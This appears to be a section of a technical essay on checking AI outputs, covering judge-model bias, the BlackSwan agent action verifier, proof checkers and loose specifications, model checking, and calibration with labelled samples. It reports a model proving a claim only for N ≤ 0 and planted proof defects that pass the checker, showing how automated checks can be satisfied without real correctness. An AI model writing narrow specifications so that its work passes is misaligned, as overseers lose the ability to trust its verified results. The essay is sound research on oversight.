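A judge model's scores need correction even when its agreement with human labels is high. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge that agrees with the labels 85% of the time is guaranteed to order two models correctly only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. A judge with high agreement can even reverse a ranking completely. Suppose a judge is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions. One model is right on those 80 and 10 others, and a second model is right on the same 80 and 15 others. The judge marks the extra right answers as wrong and the models' remaining wrong answers as right, so it gives the models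 90 and 85 points when they deserve 90 and 95.

The limit applies to how precisely a team can measure a model's average score. It doesn't restrict how many individual faults a checker can find. A model that writes a failing test may find a fault that nobody would have labelled.

### Looking for evidence against an action

Checkers that gather observations don't have to rely on the answers they would have given themselves. *Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Oh, Heo and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that act for a user, such as by sending messages or payments. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who attended. The agent can confirm the amount and the guest list and still charge someone who cancelled by message.

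Their system, BlackSwan, intervenes whenever an action would change something:

1. Expect. The model states what the action should achieve, here that every person who attended pays an equal share.
2. Suspect. It lists specific ways in which the action could be wrong, each tied to a part of the code that would carry it out. The list of people to charge, for instance, might include someone who didn't come.
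3. Test. It looks for evidence on each suspicion, either in what it has already seen or through actions that only read data. It might search the messages for cancellations.
4. Decide. If the evidence confirms any suspicion, the agent drafts a different action. Otherwise it goes ahead.

The model has to finish its list of suspicions before it looks for new evidence, so that it can't choose only ones it expects to dismiss.

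Oh and colleagues tested BlackSwan with the model Qwen3.5-27B on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps in which fixed tests decide whether a task succeeded. On the 417 hardest tasks, the agent succeeded 58.4% of the time without checking and 84.7% with BlackSwan. An earlier method, ACCORD, also reads data before it acts, but looks for evidence that the action is *right*. ACCORD reached 63.5% in Oh and colleagues' runs and 69.8% in its original paper.

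These results count against a strict version of the second premise. The same model proposed and checked the actions, so it could have repeated its own mistakes, but it caught many of them. The comparison with ACCORD suggests that checking depends on what the model looks for as well as what evidence it can access, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

A mistake still goes through if the model doesn't check for it. If the model doesn't generate the possibility that guests may have cancelled, it won't search the messages. BlackSwan also carries out an action when it can't confirm or rule out a suspected mistake in advance. The model also has to interpret what it finds, and it can make the same kind of error as POPPER's relevance judge, which let through a test that was irrelevant to the hypothesis.

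### What a proof leaves open

A proof checker is an ordinary program that verifies a mathematical argument step by step. A model can write the proof, but its confidence has no effect on whether the checker accepts it. The checker verifies that a program satisfies a specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. If a model also writes the specification, it can make mistakes there that the checker may not catch.

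*From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a loop that adds the numbers from N down to 1. The correct specification gives the sum as N(N + 1)/2 for every N from zero upwards. A model could prove the claim only for N = 0, where the loop never runs. That proof would be valid, but it would not cover any positive N.

Models sometimes write specifications that cover too few inputs. Zhai and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Luna a loop that adds numbers, and with two of three versions of the instructions, the model proved its claim only for N ≤ 0. A separate check of which inputs the claim covered caught both errors. With the third version, which included detailed advice from experts, the model avoided the mistake on this program but made it on another.

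Other parts of the proof can be wrong as well:

- A definition may be too narrow. One specification for splitting text into words recognised only 4 of the 29 characters that Python treats as spaces.
- The rules that describe the programming language may be wrong. An early rule gave 1 as the remainder of 7 divided by −3, while Python gives −2.
- The claim may cover only runs that end. A program that runs forever then satisfies it without producing any result.

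To test whether a model can find such gaps, Zhai and colleagues prepared 12 pairs of proofs, one sound and one with a planted defect. All 24 passed the proof checker. In one defective proof, an added rule skipped a faulty piece of code and supplied the required result. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound proofs. This result is encouraging, but with only 12 defective proofs, the true detection rate could be as low as 76%.

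Using an LLM to judge the specification also brings back the problem of shared errors. The paper's main result, success on all 164 tasks of a programming benchmark, includes verdicts from AI audits, and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the original solutions. The proof checker still considerably reduces what must be judged, from every step the program takes to a short statement of what it should do.

*Agentic Model Checking* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that derives a function's specification partly from how other code uses the function. In one example, the function reads four bytes of memory without checking that they exist. A language model first proposes that the function is safe whenever it receives a valid address. The model checker, a tool that searches all runs up to a certain length for a violation, finds a counterexample in which fewer than four bytes are available. The language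 model then adds the requirement that four bytes be readable, and the tool confirms that the function is safe under that condition.

The tool also checks whether the callers meet the requirement. This matters because a model that sees only the function may mistake a bug for intended behaviour and write it into the specification. Checking the callers helps if they were written for the correct behaviour, but it does not cover outside programs that call the function with less memory. Sun and colleagues therefore claim only that their results hold within the chosen bounds and under the stated conditions.

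### Different models and a labelled sample

A simpler response is to use checkers from different companies. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that this reduces shared errors only somewhat, and less for the most accurate models. How a team combines the checkers also matters. If one model's failing test is enough to expose a bug, each additional model can only help. In PBT-Bench, tests pooled from eight models found nearly every planted bug. In a majority vote, however, two checkers that miss the same fault outvote one that detects it.

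Li found that combining judges reduced error in customer service but not in coding. The four customer-service judges had errors in opposite directions, and requiring three of them to accept a conversation reduced the error in comparing the two agents to 2.7 points on airline tasks and 0.5 on retail tasks. The three coding judges were biased in the same direction, and a majority vote had an average error of 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.8 for a single judge. Without labels, the team could not have known whether the judges' errors pointed in the same direction.

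A labelled sample addresses the problem of shared errors directly, provided it comes from the outputs the team is now judging. Some teams monitor a judge by having it repeatedly score the same old labelled outputs. That would reveal a change in the judge, but not that a new agent makes more convincing mistakes.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses a small labelled sample to adjust the threshold of a test. Suppose a team will release a system if at most 10% of its answers are wrong, and the sample shows that the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. If exactly 10% of the answers were wrong, the judge would flag 0.8 × 10% + 0.05 × 90% = 12.5% of all answers, so the team should compare the share of answers the judge flags with 12.5% instead of 10%. It must also allow for the uncertainty in both estimated rates, which can be large when the sample contains few wrong answers.

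The labels have to come from people or from running the system, because labels from a model may contain the same errors as the verdicts. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* had human scores for only 15 of its 54 code samples. The researchers calibrated a model on those scores and used it to label the other 39, which the paper calls "a real weakness". Human labels aren't perfect either. In the web-browsing data that Li used, two experts agreed on 89% of the runs that both had labelled.

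A team can also measure the correlation between its own checkers by planting faults and counting how many both miss. For two checkers that each miss 20% of faults, 100 planted faults should produce about 4 joint misses if the checkers are independent and about 12 if their correlation ρ is 0.5, a difference that is usually large enough to tell the two cases apart. Collecting 100 natural faults would take much more work. If 1% of code changes are faulty, somebody would have to examine about 10,000 changes.
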